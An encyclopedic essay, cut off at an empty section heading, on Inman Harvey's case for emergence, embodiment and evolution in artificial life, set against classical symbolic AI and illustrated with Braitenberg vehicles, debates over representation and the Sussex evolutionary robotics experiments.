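# Inman Harvey's "The 3 Es of Artificial Life": emergence, embodiment and evolution

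## Harvey, artificial life and the AI it opposed

The three Es of artificial life are emergence, embodiment and evolution. Inman Harvey (1948–2026), a British researcher at the University of Sussex and one of the founders of evolutionary robotics, defended all three for more than thirty years. Researchers in artificial life study life and lifelike behaviour by building systems that show it, in software, robots or chemistry. The field's rival was classical AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of internal symbols by rules, largely apart from any body. A classical AI programmer wrote down what the machine should know and how it should reason. If the machine had a body, the body delivered inputs and carried out decisions. Harvey held that intelligent behaviour emerges from the interaction of many simple parts, that the body and its surroundings are among those parts, and that selection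 over many generations can find working designs that no engineer would have drawn up.

No text by Harvey titled "The 3 Es of Artificial Life" has turned up, and its date, venue and form are unknown. Neither Harvey (2024), *Publications by Inman Harvey*, nor the *Inman Harvey* page of the computer science bibliography dblp lists it. Both lists stop in mid-2024, so a later piece would not appear in them. Harvey's arguments on the three subjects are in papers that are easier to date. *Untimed and misrepresented* (1996) and *Misrepresentations* (2008) discuss internal representation. *Cognition is not Computation* (1997) discusses the comparison between minds and computers, and *Evolutionary Robotics: the Sussex Approach* (1997), which he wrote with four colleagues, covers the robots. *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) compares the fields.

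Harvey came to artificial life indirectly. Phil Husbands, his colleague for three decades, wrote in the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2026) that Harvey entered Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1966 to study mathematics, moved toward philosophy, and graduated in 1969 in mathematics and moral sciences. He spent a year on social anthropology, travelled, and from 1973 ran an import-export business centred on trade with Afghanistan. In 1988 he returned to study at Sussex, taking a master's course in knowledge-based systems, a branch of the AI he would spend his career opposing. His doctoral thesis provided the theoretical basis for the work on evolutionary robotics that he, Husbands and Dave Cliff did in the 1990s. He joined the faculty in 1999, directed the master's course in evolutionary and adaptive systems from 2000 to 2011, then retired and continued to publish. He also argued about machine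 learning for forty years with Geoffrey Hinton, a friend from school. He died suddenly on 5 June 2026. The International Society for Artificial Life (2026), which had given him its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2015, called him "a towering figure". Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *ALIFE 2026*, dedicated the proceedings of that year's artificial life conference to his memory.

### The case for symbols

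Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, stated the theory behind classical AI precisely in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two more conditions connect the symbols to something beyond themselves. An expression designates an object if the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The machine interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the machine can carry out that process. An ordinary computer running a stored program meets all these conditions.

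Newell and Simon's hypothesis was that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The sufficiency claim is that any large enough symbol system can be organised to act intelligently. The bolder necessity claim is that anything that acts with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease. They meant it as a broad statement about how part of nature works, which evidence could support or overturn, and not as a definition of intelligence.

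There was a good deal of evidence. In 1956 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 and used with a mobile robot named Shakey, represented the world as a list of logical statements. Each action had a list of conditions that must hold beforehand, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. Picking up a block, for example, requires an empty hand and a block with nothing on top of it; it deletes "the hand is empty" and adds "the hand holds the block". Given a goal, the planner looks for a chain of actions that turns the present list into one that contains the goal. The same planner can stack blocks or route parcels once somebody has written the lists. In 1997,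 after Harvey had begun his work, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching some 200 million positions a second.

There is an argument for classical AI besides the record of these programs. People think about things that are not in front of them, such as next week's journey, a move they decide against, or a number too large to count to. It is hard to see how anyone could do so without something inside that stands for the absent thing, and symbols do this explicitly. Symbols can also be recombined, so a system that can express "the block is on the table" and has a symbol for the box can express "the box is on the table" without further training. And a person can read the resulting plan or proof line by line and find the mistake in it. A critic of classical AI has to explain these abilities another way or show that they matter less than they seem to.

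Symbolic AI had trouble with ordinary surroundings. In the late 1970s Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels, crossed a room full of chairs by photographing the scene, building an internal model of the obstacles, planning a path, rolling forward about a metre, and repeating the process. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and if somebody moved a chair while the computer was working, the plan was out of date. A defender of symbolic AI could fairly blame slow hardware and poor vision rather than the theory, but another possible explanation was that building an internal model was itself the mistake.

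### Langton's artificial life

Penny describes "artificial life" as a late-1980s label for a range of mostly computer-based work, including bottom-up robotics and simulations of evolution, that sought alternatives to conventional AI. Christopher Langton, who organised the first workshop under that name at Los Alamos in 1987, defined the field as the study of man-made systems that behave in ways characteristic of natural living systems. He argued that biology could generalise only from the carbon-based life of one planet, and that building other examples would let it study life as it could be.

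In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton recalled defining his subject as "Life made by Man rather than by Nature" and said he had become increasingly unhappy with the distinction between natural and artificial on which the phrase depends. The philosopher Mark Bedau avoided this difficulty by defining the field through its method. His 2003 review, *Artificial life*, described it as an attempt to understand the essential general properties of living systems by synthesising lifelike behaviour in software, hardware and biochemicals. Those properties include autonomous, adaptive and intelligent behaviour, so artificial life overlaps with cognitive science, and this overlap made it a competitor to classical AI.

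Langton's method reversed the classical order of work. The programmer writes rules for many simple units, each of which responds only to its own neighbourhood, and no rule describes what the whole should do. One of his favourite illustrations was Craig Reynolds's 1987 flocking program. Every simulated bird follows three rules: keep clear of the birds close by, match their speed and direction, and steer toward the middle of the group. The birds form a flock that splits around a pillar and closes up on the far side, though Reynolds wrote no rule for splitting or for the flock as a whole. A classical programmer might instead have given one controller a map of all the birds and a plan for their formation.

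The flocking example shows only that orderly behaviour in a group does not by itself imply a central plan. It was useful mainly against the habit, common in AI and psychology, of seeing organised behaviour and assuming there is a matching set of instructions inside. It does not address Newell and Simon's harder claims.

Artificial life researchers also disagreed among themselves about whether life needs a body. Langton held that life depends on how a thing is organised, not on what it is made of, which seemed to imply that a process inside a computer could be alive. Hayles describes how the field divided over this, with some researchers concentrating on simulations and insisting that embodiment was unnecessary, and others arguing that only embodied forms could capture the richness of an organism's interactions. She also observes that people who came from cognitive science and computer science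 easily carried over a disembodied view of information. Langton's simulated creatures resembled Newell and Simon's programs in this respect, since both could run on any suitable computer.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had watched the Stanford Cart at work, took the body as his starting point. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he proposed dividing a robot's controller into behaviours that each ran all the way from sensors to motors, instead of into stages for perceiving, modelling, planning and acting. His first such robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest turned the robot away from obstacles. The second made it wander, choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so. The third picked out distant places with sonar and steered toward them. The layers ran at the same time, and a higher one could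 override signals in a lower one. The lowest layer also worked alone, so Allen could still avoid obstacles if the exploring layer broke down.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. When the part of the controller that found cans had lined the robot up with one, it sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. No part of the machine held a plan for fetching cans, although an observer would naturally say that Herbert wanted a can, saw one and decided to take it. The state of the world carried the information from one part to the next. Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date.

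Indiana University's *embodied and situated cognition* describes this style of robotics as relying on simple, self-organising components and the robot's nonlinear interaction with its environment, rather than on computing behaviour from abstract knowledge. "Nonlinear" means that effects do not simply add up, so a small change in the angle at which Allen meets a corner may send it down a different corridor.

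Brooks supported the engineering with an argument from natural history. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once the ability to move and react is in place. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the time natural selection took over a problem depends on pressures and accidents that an engineer doesn't face. Deep Blue also played chess without being able to move around. The argument does support doubt that competent behaviour requires symbolic reasoning, since much competent animal behaviour came before anything like it, and perhaps much human behaviour still runs without it. Newell and Simon could answer that they had spoken of *general* intelligent action, which a can-collecting machine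 like Herbert lacks. Much of the later dispute is about whether methods that work for Herbert can be extended to things that people do with language and plans.

### How the three Es fit together

Brooks designed his layers by hand, an approach Harvey disagreed with. In *Issues in evolutionary robotics* (1993), Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued that designing such controllers by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as they grow more complex. Counting the possible interactions suggests why. Ten modules can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, not counting interactions among three or more modules or those that, like Herbert's, pass through the world. They proposed using artificial evolution to design the controllers instead.

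Emergence means that patterns or behaviour appear at one level of description without being written into the parts at a lower level. A level of description is the vocabulary used to describe a system, such as circuit components, behaviour or goals. Embodiment means that an agent's behaviour depends on its body and on its continuous interaction with its surroundings. Artificial evolution is a way of designing systems by repeatedly selecting, copying and randomly varying candidates.

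In evolutionary robotics the candidates are usually controllers. The experimenter encodes them as strings of numbers or symbols, which serve as artificial genes. The computer starts with a population of random strings, builds a controller from each, and runs it in a real or simulated robot. A fitness function scores each controller, and can be as simple as the distance the robot travels without a collision. The computer then makes more copies of the strings that scored higher, with small random changes, and repeats the cycle. The experimenter defines success but does not need to know how a successful controller works.

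That last feature ties evolution to emergence. If the behaviour of a system is not written into its parts, a designer cannot work out from the desired behaviour which parts to use. Selection avoids this problem because it acts on the behaviour of the whole and keeps whatever arrangement produced it. Embodiment is connected to both emergence and evolution, because the body and the world supply many of the interactions from which behaviour emerges and also set the test that a controller has to pass. A heavy leg that swings forward under its own weight can reduce the controller's work, and evolution can exploit this whether or not anyone has noticed it.

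The three ideas also don't have to be used together. Brooks's work used emergence and embodiment without artificial evolution. Tom Ray's Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, had evolution and emergence but no body in the ordinary sense. Its short programs copied themselves and competed for space in a computer's memory, and parasites emerged that used their neighbours' copying instructions. An engineer who uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve a factory timetable needs neither emergence nor embodiment. So evidence for one idea is not automatically evidence for the others, and the case for combining all three depends on how hard it is to design embodied, emergent systems without evolution.

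For Harvey, combining emergence, embodiment and evolution was a way of doing philosophy as much as engineering. In the abstract of a talk at Goldsmiths in London, he argued that anyone who designs an autonomous robot works from some philosophical position, like it or not. That position shapes the robot's design, so it is tested in the real world and not only in argument. He called this "doing philosophy of mind with a screwdriver". The talk was also to consider whether evolution might produce robots that "really want to do things" and do not merely go through the motions. His old web page, *Inman Harvey*, listed among his "pet hates" the use of "internal representation", "information" and particularly "computation", all working vocabulary of classical AI, without thought about what the words meant. This complaint applied to colleagues in artificial life as much as to the followers of Newell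 and Simon.

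## Emergence, explanation and levels of description

Harvey objected to loose words because he thought much of the confusion in AI came from mixing two vocabularies, one for a creature's physical parts and another for what the creature does and wants. A very simple robot illustrates the difference.

### A robot that seeks light

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toy vehicle has two drive wheels and a light sensor at each front corner. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp stands ahead and to the right, so the right sensor reads 0.8 and the left reads 0.6. If a reading of 1 turns a wheel at 10 centimetres a second, the left wheel runs at 8 and the right at 6. With the wheels 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns right at (8 − 6)/10 = 0.2 radians a second, or about 11 degrees a second. When it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it runs straight. If it overshoots,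 the left sensor reads higher, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns back.

An observer would say that the vehicle seeks light, but none of its components does. A sensor produces a voltage, and a motor turns at a speed that depends on it. If the wires are uncrossed, the same components make the vehicle turn away from the lamp. Steering depends on the angle between the vehicle's heading and the lamp, which is not a property of the vehicle or the lamp alone. With the wires crossed, a distant lamp and a small angle *b*, the angle shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to its size, d*b*/d*t* ≈ −*kb*, where *k* depends on the sensors, the motors and the wheel spacing.

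Harvey used a vehicle of this kind, designed by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005). He pointed out that the circuit can be described completely without mental terms, yet an observer will still call the behaviour goal-directed. He called the language of goals and desires "mentalese" and wanted engineers to keep it out of their descriptions of mechanism. Even a sensor's label can introduce it. An infrared detector's output voltage depends on the distance to the nearest object, but also on the background light and the surface material, so an engineer who labels it "distance to wall" is already interpreting it.

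Harvey compared the mind to the timekeeping of a clock. One can fully specify the pendulum, weights and cogs without mentioning time, and when a clock runs fast, no cog is in a state of running fast. He thought the word "state" misled people. The physical state of a clock or a brain is the list of current values of all its relevant variables, and it changes from instant to instant, whereas a belief or a fear lasts. He argued that philosophers who equate mental states with brain states usually mean that some part of the brain holds a steady pattern for as long as a belief lasts, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. He said his group could demonstrate robots for which this was false. Explaining what these robots did required taking into account their surroundings and how they were currently interacting with them.

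One such robot is enough to refute the claim that a mental state always needs a steady internal pattern, but we can learn little from it about how brains usually work. When a monkey has to remember for several seconds where a light flashed, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex keep firing until it responds. This looks very much like the steady pattern Harvey's opponents had in mind.

Harvey had taken a more sweeping position in *Untimed and Misrepresented* (Harvey, 1992), which the *AISB Quarterly* printed in 1996. He held that one can attribute cognition only to an organism together with its world, so treating it as something the brain does is a "category error". The phrase recalls Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Harvey said he was assuming this view, not arguing for it. The vehicle supports it for light-seeking,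 where the lamp is part of the behaviour, but it is less clear that the view holds for a person doing sums in the dark.

### Who represents what to whom

Harvey applied the same discipline to "internal representation". In *Misrepresentations*, Harvey (2008) blamed much of the controversy over the term on people who use it in several incompatible senses and are reluctant to admit it. In his own analysis, which he set out in 1992 and repeated almost unchanged in 2005, representation is a relation with four places: "P is used by Q to represent R to S". On a road map, for instance, the mapmaker (Q) uses a blue line (P) to represent a motorway (R) to a driver (S).

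A blue line on a map represents a motorway only by convention. Harvey gave the example of beckoning, which Europeans and Americans do by crooking a forefinger and Turks do by holding the hand palm down and flapping it. Because a sign can mean different things in different communities, a claim about its meaning is incomplete unless it includes who is using the sign and for whom. Mathematicians can safely leave this out because they share their conventions. Harvey thought the habit of leaving it out had led people to believe that symbols stand for things by themselves.

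Computer programs are an intermediate case. A programmer uses a variable called "pop_size" to represent the size of a population to herself and to other users. But users may never see a counter inside the program. Harvey suggested that the programmer pictures the program as a staff of little people, some keeping the count and others consulting it, and that the counter represents something within this picture. The picture is harmless because the programmer divided the work herself and the program listing shows how.

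A trained neural network may have no such division. It consists of nodes, connections of different strengths, and rules for updating them. To say that activity in the middle of the network represents something, an observer must split the network into modules and treat one as sending messages to another. The network can be split in many ways, which give different answers about what represents what. One might prefer modules with many connections inside them and few between them, but Harvey noted that the usual division into layers generally fails that test. He concluded that "this network contains internal representations" is shorthand for "I propose to divide the network like this". He allowed that the proposal might be useful, but said this would have to be tested by experiment.

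People who don't specify the users of a representation tend to assume an inner observer. Suppose someone explains the crossed-wire vehicle by saying that its sensors build a picture of where the lamp is. Something must then read the picture and steer by it, so the reader already has the light-seeking ability the picture was meant to explain. If the reader uses a picture of its own, it needs another reader inside it. Philosophers call this inner observer a homunculus, or little man. Harvey gave a guest lecture on the subject in 2011, which Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014) includes under the title "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads".

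Harvey did not object to homunculi in ordinary speech, such as explaining central heating by saying that the thermostat notices the cold and tells the boiler to come on. The metaphor fails as an explanation of how physical parts give rise to a mind, because it puts a mind among the parts. He compared the mistake to Beatrix Potter's explanation that rabbits fall asleep after eating lettuce because lettuce is "soporific".

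The philosopher Daniel Dennett had offered a way out of the regress in the 1970s. A theorist may begin with a clever homunculus as long as she then replaces it with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with stupider ones still, until each one's job is simple enough for a switch. Computer programs work this way, so explanations that refer to inner readers need not be circular. Harvey's case then depends on whether brains and evolved controllers can be broken down into such teams, which is an empirical question that the homunculus objection cannot settle.

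Harvey also wrote in 2005 that he knew of no other well-defined account of internal representation, but Ruth Millikan had published one in 1984. On her theory, one part of an organism produces a sign, another part uses it, and natural selection fixes its meaning. A honeybee's dance stands for the location of nectar because, over the bees' evolutionary history, following the dance benefited them when it matched the location. This account fills the roles of Q and S without requiring a person in either, and it explains where the convention came from, as Harvey had asked any account to do. It might also apply to his own evolved robots, since selection shaped their internal signals too. Harvey could still reply that the observer chooses how to divide the system into a producer and a user. That reply is stronger for a network whose parts are hard to separate than for a case like the dance, where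 the producer and user are two different bees.

Marcin Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argues that the possibility of error makes internal representation real. An agent that learns from its mistakes must have had something wrong, so it must contain states that can misrepresent and that affect what it does. The crossed-wire vehicle will drive at the lamp's reflection in a window forever, and only the onlooker calls this a mistake. To learn to ignore reflections, the vehicle would need an internal change that depended on its earlier failures. Harvey could describe this as a change in connection strengths, but Miłkowski would answer that this description leaves out why the change was an improvement.

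Some evidence supports Harvey's view that the word "representation" has no settled meaning. In an interview with The Transmitter (2025), a researcher described a survey with about 800 responses from philosophers, psychologists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists. The respondents were unsure which brain activity counts as representing something, and they tended to prefer plainer causal descriptions. Their uncertainty is a good reason to define the term before using it, but scientists can be unsure how to apply a word even when the thing it describes exists.

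### The astronomer's problem

Harvey's case against computation parallels his case against representation. An astronomer runs an algorithm to predict the next eclipse, but the sun, moon and earth run no algorithm as they move. Predicting the eclipse is a problem only for the astronomer. Similarly, Harvey argued, someone might write a program that predicts an animal's next move, but this would not mean that the animal's brain uses a similar program.

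The comparison between the moon and the frog is only partly fair. A frog that misjudges where a fly will be goes hungry, and frogs descend from ancestors that judged well, so catching the fly can reasonably be called the frog's problem. Nothing comparable happens to the moon if it arrives late. The eclipse example does show, however, that being able to compute a thing's behaviour is no evidence that the thing itself computes.

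Harvey (1997), in *Cognition is not computation; Evolution is not optimisation*, proposed an alternative. He wrote that artificial neural networks can compute an output from an input, but that cognition requires a way to implement a dynamical system. A dynamical system is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its rate of change from the present values of all the variables. The rule for the angle *b* is a small example. Harvey wanted networks with feedback and their own timing. These are hard to design, so he turned to artificial evolution, and the second half of his title concerns how to use it. Complex controllers take so long to evolve that researchers have to adapt what has already evolved to each new task instead of starting afresh. Standard genetic algorithms, which people use to optimise a solution to one problem, need adjusting for this.

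The most concrete part of the argument was about timing. In a formal computation only the order of the steps matters, so a slow machine gets the same answer as a fast one. But if the crossed-wire vehicle's wheels responded five seconds late, it would keep turning after it faced the lamp and swing well past it, even though the table that matches sensor readings to wheel speeds would stay the same. Harvey complained that the neural network researchers of his day mostly studied two special cases: networks in which every signal takes exactly one clock tick, and networks that update one randomly chosen node at a time. Both are easier to analyse than a network whose connections have different delays, and he thought the computer metaphor had made it seem natural to neglect those delays.

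Harvey's group, however, usually ran its dynamical networks as simulations on an ordinary computer. He had rightly said that calculating the path of a cricket ball does not turn the ball into a computer, but a simulated network connected to motors steers a real robot, while a simulated ball has no such physical effect. So a digital computer running in real time can produce the behaviour Harvey was interested in. His argument still supports a narrower claim, that a table of inputs and correct outputs is a poor description of how such a robot works, because it leaves out the timing and the effect of each movement on what the robot senses next.

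### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr also insisted on separate levels of description, but he treated computation as part of the explanation. In *Vision* (1982), he asked for three accounts of any device that processes information. The computational account covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic account covers how inputs and outputs are encoded and the steps between them. The hardware account covers the physical parts. In Marr's example, a cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference. The register may represent numbers as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as needed, and it can do this with cogs or transistors.

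The computational account explains why two tills made of entirely different parts produce the same total, which a list of their parts could not explain. Harvey's four-place formula applies easily to the till, since the shop uses the digits to represent a price to the customer. The eye is a harder case because nobody reads the signals the retina sends. Marr and Ellen Hildreth argued in 1980 that early vision finds edges by blurring the image slightly and finding where brightness changes fastest. Many retinal cells respond to light in the centre of a small patch and are inhibited by light around it, or the reverse. This arrangement roughly performs the required calculation, so the theory gives a reason why the cells are wired this way.

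Harvey could accept much of this. He distinguished two senses of "rational". The first applies to explicit reasoning, which he thought only humans do, with the help of language. The second applies to anything that looks well designed for its purpose, such as a dolphin's shape, which is rational for swimming although no dolphin worked it out. He could say that the retina's wiring is rational in the second sense, and that "calculation" is the biologist's summary of why selection kept it. But Marr's account of edges applies equally to a camera, which has a different history and different parts, so dropping that account would lose something that neither the physics of the retina nor its ancestry supplies.

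Harvey drew support from a 1977 essay in which Marr conceded that some problems may not divide into steps that an algorithm can take one at a time. In such problems, many processes act at once, and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. Marr gave protein folding as a likely example. Harvey argued that parts of the brain could be like this, and that dividing them into modules that pass messages would then be arbitrary. He pointed out that many more fibres run back from the visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay on the way from the eye, than run forward to it from the retina. This is hard to reconcile with a one-way sequence from perception to planning to action. It is less of a problem for Marr's computational level, since an algorithm may contain feedback.

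### Things that are absent or abstract

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the most direct reply to this line of thought in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They granted that a device in constant contact with its surroundings can often manage without internal representations, but objected that the chosen examples were all cases where the feature that guides behaviour can always be sensed. Other tasks, which they called "representation-hungry", concern things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or require an agent to group things that share no simple physical feature. A burglar looking for valuables has to treat a gold ring, a rare stamp and a signed letter alike, and to treat a brass ring differently although it looks much like the gold one. Something inside the burglar must respond in the same way to all the valuables, and Clark and Toribio saw no reason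 not to call it a representation.

The crossed-wire vehicle fails at such tasks, since it stops seeking the lamp when someone switches the lamp off. Suppose a designer adds a component that stores the difference between the two sensor readings and loses half of it every five seconds. If the difference was 0.2 when the lamp went out, 0.05 remains ten seconds later. If this stored value drives the wheels, the vehicle still turns toward the side where the lamp was, at a quarter of its earlier rate. Clark and Toribio could reasonably call the stored value a simple stand-in for the absent lamp. Harvey could call it a variable that depends on past light, and add that it represents the lamp only if one splits the vehicle into a part that stores the difference and a part that steers. Both descriptions are correct here, and the split is obvious because the designer built it in.

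Harvey also cited some sun-following plants that turn overnight to face where the sun will rise. When that direction changes, they learn the new one in a couple of days. He took this as evidence that anticipation requires neither a human mind nor explicit reasoning. The example doesn't count against Clark and Toribio, though, because something in the plant must still carry information about the sun's direction while the sun is below the horizon.

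Harvey relied on language to explain planning and abstract thought. He suggested that people first developed words to coordinate with each other and that thinking came afterwards, "for the language of thought is language". Someone who plans next week's journey is using public symbols, with herself as both speaker and hearer, which fills all four places in the formula. This account is attractive for explicit planning, but it works less well for animals that have no language and still behave as if they remember particular absent things. Scrub jays, for example, return to food they hid days before and choose what to dig up according to how long it has been buried.

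Harvey's remaining evidence was the evolved networks, which controlled robots even though nobody had designed symbols into them. He reported that analysis typically found no planning module and no obvious place-holders for outside objects. But he also wrote in the same chapter that evolved controllers are often so opaque that it may be impossible to work out how they work. If so, failing to find representations in them is weak evidence that there are none. The robots do show that a designer need not build in representations, but whether selection sometimes produces them, especially for the tasks Clark and Toribio described, remains in dispute.

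### Whether emergence is only a matter of vocabulary

Two accounts from within artificial life define emergence as something more definite than a change of vocabulary from voltages to light-seeking. Carlos Gershenson, who works on complex systems, defined it in a 2023 article as information that is absent at one scale and present at another. For example, a record of the vehicle's path over several minutes indicates where it is going, which the speeds of its wheels at one instant do not.

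In 2012 Gershenson and Nelson Fernández proposed a way to measure this. They scaled Shannon's measure of information, which is higher the less predictable a sequence is, to run from 0 to 1, and called the result emergence, *E*. They defined self-organisation as *S* = 1 − *E* and complexity as *C* = 4*ES*. For a record of which wheel is faster at each second, *E* is 0 if it is always the left and 1 if it is left or right at random with equal chances. Complexity reaches its maximum of 1 when *E* is one half, which happens if the right wheel is faster about 11 per cent of the time. Coin-tossing oddly gets the top score for emergence, and *E* alone clearly does not identify organised behaviour. But two people who use the same record and the same scale must get the same number, even if they prefer different words for what they see.

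Observers have to choose the record and the scale, and Gershenson treats information as relative to an observer. Harvey would have been comfortable with that. He thought an observer has to choose what to describe, but may not describe it in any way he likes. On his view, science is objective when its predictions do not depend on incidental facts about the scientist, such as nationality or location. For example, whether the vehicle reaches the lamp does not depend on whether anyone describes it as seeking light.

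Bedau's account is more demanding. In 1997 he called a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and starting conditions only by simulating the system step by step. The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle, and the only known way to find that number is to run the game. If there is no shortcut, that is a fact about the system, not about the vocabulary used to describe it. But it is usually hard to prove that no shortcut exists, so a claim of weak emergence may have to be withdrawn if someone finds one.

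By Bedau's standard the crossed-wire vehicle is not emergent, because the equation for *b* is a shortcut that lets anyone predict, without simulation, that the vehicle will turn to face the lamp. Harvey's distinction between vocabularies still applies to the vehicle, but an engineer who wanted a light-seeking vehicle could work out that the wires should cross. The distinction therefore cannot by itself justify artificial evolution. To justify it, Harvey needed systems that are emergent in something close to Bedau's sense.

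## Embodiment and evolution in the Sussex robots

Harvey's case for artificial evolution started from embodiment. If behaviour comes from a brain, a body and their surroundings acting together, an engineer cannot safely build it one module at a time, because the modules affect one another through the world as well as through their wires. Suppose the crossed-wire vehicle has a second module that turns it left when a low wall comes close on its right. If the lamp shines over that wall, every left turn moves the lamp further to the vehicle's right, and the light-seeking module turns the vehicle back. The vehicle can shuttle beside the wall indefinitely, even though each module works correctly on its own.

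Selection is based on the performance of the whole robot, so nobody has to decide how to divide it into modules. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued against hand design only for robots that need sophisticated interactions with their surroundings. Brooks had managed to design several interacting layers by hand, so evolution is worth the effort only for robots that a designer as good as Brooks could not design that way.

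### The network and the algorithm

For controllers, Harvey's group in its later work often used the continuous-time recurrent neural network, which the American researcher Randall Beer had made popular in the field. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops. Each node *i* obeys the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here yᵢ is the node's activation and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the node responds. The function σ turns the activation of any node *j* into an output between 0 and 1, and the bias θⱼ shifts the level at which that output rises. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Σⱼ adds up the weighted outputs of all the nodes, including *i* itself. Iᵢ is input from a sensor, and −yᵢ pulls the activation back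 toward zero when nothing drives it. The outputs of some nodes set the motor speeds. Evolution sets the weights, biases and time constants, a total of 35 numbers for five fully connected nodes.

A single node can have a memory. With a connection to itself of strength 10 and a bias of −5, it has two stable activation levels, one just above 0 and one just below 10. A brief input that lifts its activation past 5 sends it to the upper level, where it stays after the input ends. Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura proved in 1993 that a large enough network of this kind can imitate any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired for a limited time. Their proof guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no practical way to find weights that make a robot behave well.

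Harvey devised the microbial genetic algorithm to find them. He circulated it in 1996 and published it in 2011. He named it after bacteria, which can pass genes directly to one another. Each cycle picks two candidates at random, compares their scores, copies some genes from the winner to the loser, and mutates the loser.

In a simplified example, two eight-bit strings are scored by their number of 1s. String A is 11010010 and scores 4. String B is 01100001 and scores 3, so A wins. The computer then tosses a coin for each position, and A's bit replaces B's wherever the coin lands heads. With heads at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8, B becomes 11110000, gaining 1s at positions 1 and 4 and losing the 1 at position 8. Finally, each bit of B flips with a small probability, say one in eight. If only position 6 flips, B becomes 11110100 and scores 5, which would now beat A.

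A has not changed, so the best string always stays in the population as long as scores are exact. With a robot, the bits would encode the network's weights and the score would come from watching the robot move, so a good controller could lose through bad luck in a trial. The 1994 and 1995 experiments used other genetic algorithms, in which higher-ranked candidates were more likely to breed, but these also relied on copying and variation.

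### A robot that approaches triangles

The group's first controllers steered simulated robots with two simple light sensors. Simulating richer vision would have been slow and hard to get right, so Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers on a physical machine. Their robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres across that hung from an overhead frame. Motors moved it along the frame as if it had two wheels, and a camera pointed down at a mirror that turned to face the robot's direction of travel. The controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the camera's picture, each on a scale from 0 to 15. The position and size of the patches evolved together with the wiring of the network. The nodes were simpler than those in the equation above, with thresholds, delays and added noise, and some connections let one node silence another.

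Each of the 30 controllers in a population had four trials of about 25 seconds, starting in different directions, and was scored on the worst one. A generation took about an hour and a half. The first task was to approach a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide. Two runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. The experimenters then watched a random population, picked a robot whose movement changed when the paper came into view, and filled the next generation with copies of it. Two runs started this way produced good controllers in fewer than ten generations. After six more generations, controllers could approach a target 22 centimetres wide. The best controller also followed a white cylinder that the experimenters pushed around, although they had not selected for this.

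They then fixed a white triangle and a white rectangle to the wall, each 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 high. The fitness function rewarded the robot for approaching the triangle and penalised it for coming near the rectangle. After about 15 generations, a controller evolved that steered the robot to the triangle from all four starting positions. It used only two patches. The robot drove straight ahead when the first patch was dark and the second bright, and mostly turned otherwise. It often lined up with the edge of the rectangle, but as it got closer, both patches filled with white and it turned away. Near the triangle the first patch also brightened, but the patches were placed so that a slight turn darkened it again, and the robot carried on.

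This is good evidence for embodiment. A stationary robot facing the edge of either shape could get the same two readings, and the robot tells the shapes apart by moving, which changes the readings. An engineer who assumed that the robot must identify the shape before deciding where to go would have built something larger. But the triangle was always there to be seen, so this is not one of Clark and Toribio's representation-hungry tasks.

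Harvey and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few runs for any statistical conclusion and that a person had chosen the ancestor. They also reported that controllers evolved in daylight failed at night under artificial light, and vice versa, until the experimenters shielded the apparatus. Some controllers chased spots of reflected light along the walls. Selection made use of whatever was present during the trials, including a software error that nobody had noticed. The error had switched off the touch sensors, leaving one of their input nodes as a source of random noise, and evolution had built that noise into the circuit that made the target-following robot turn.

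### How much noise a simulation needs

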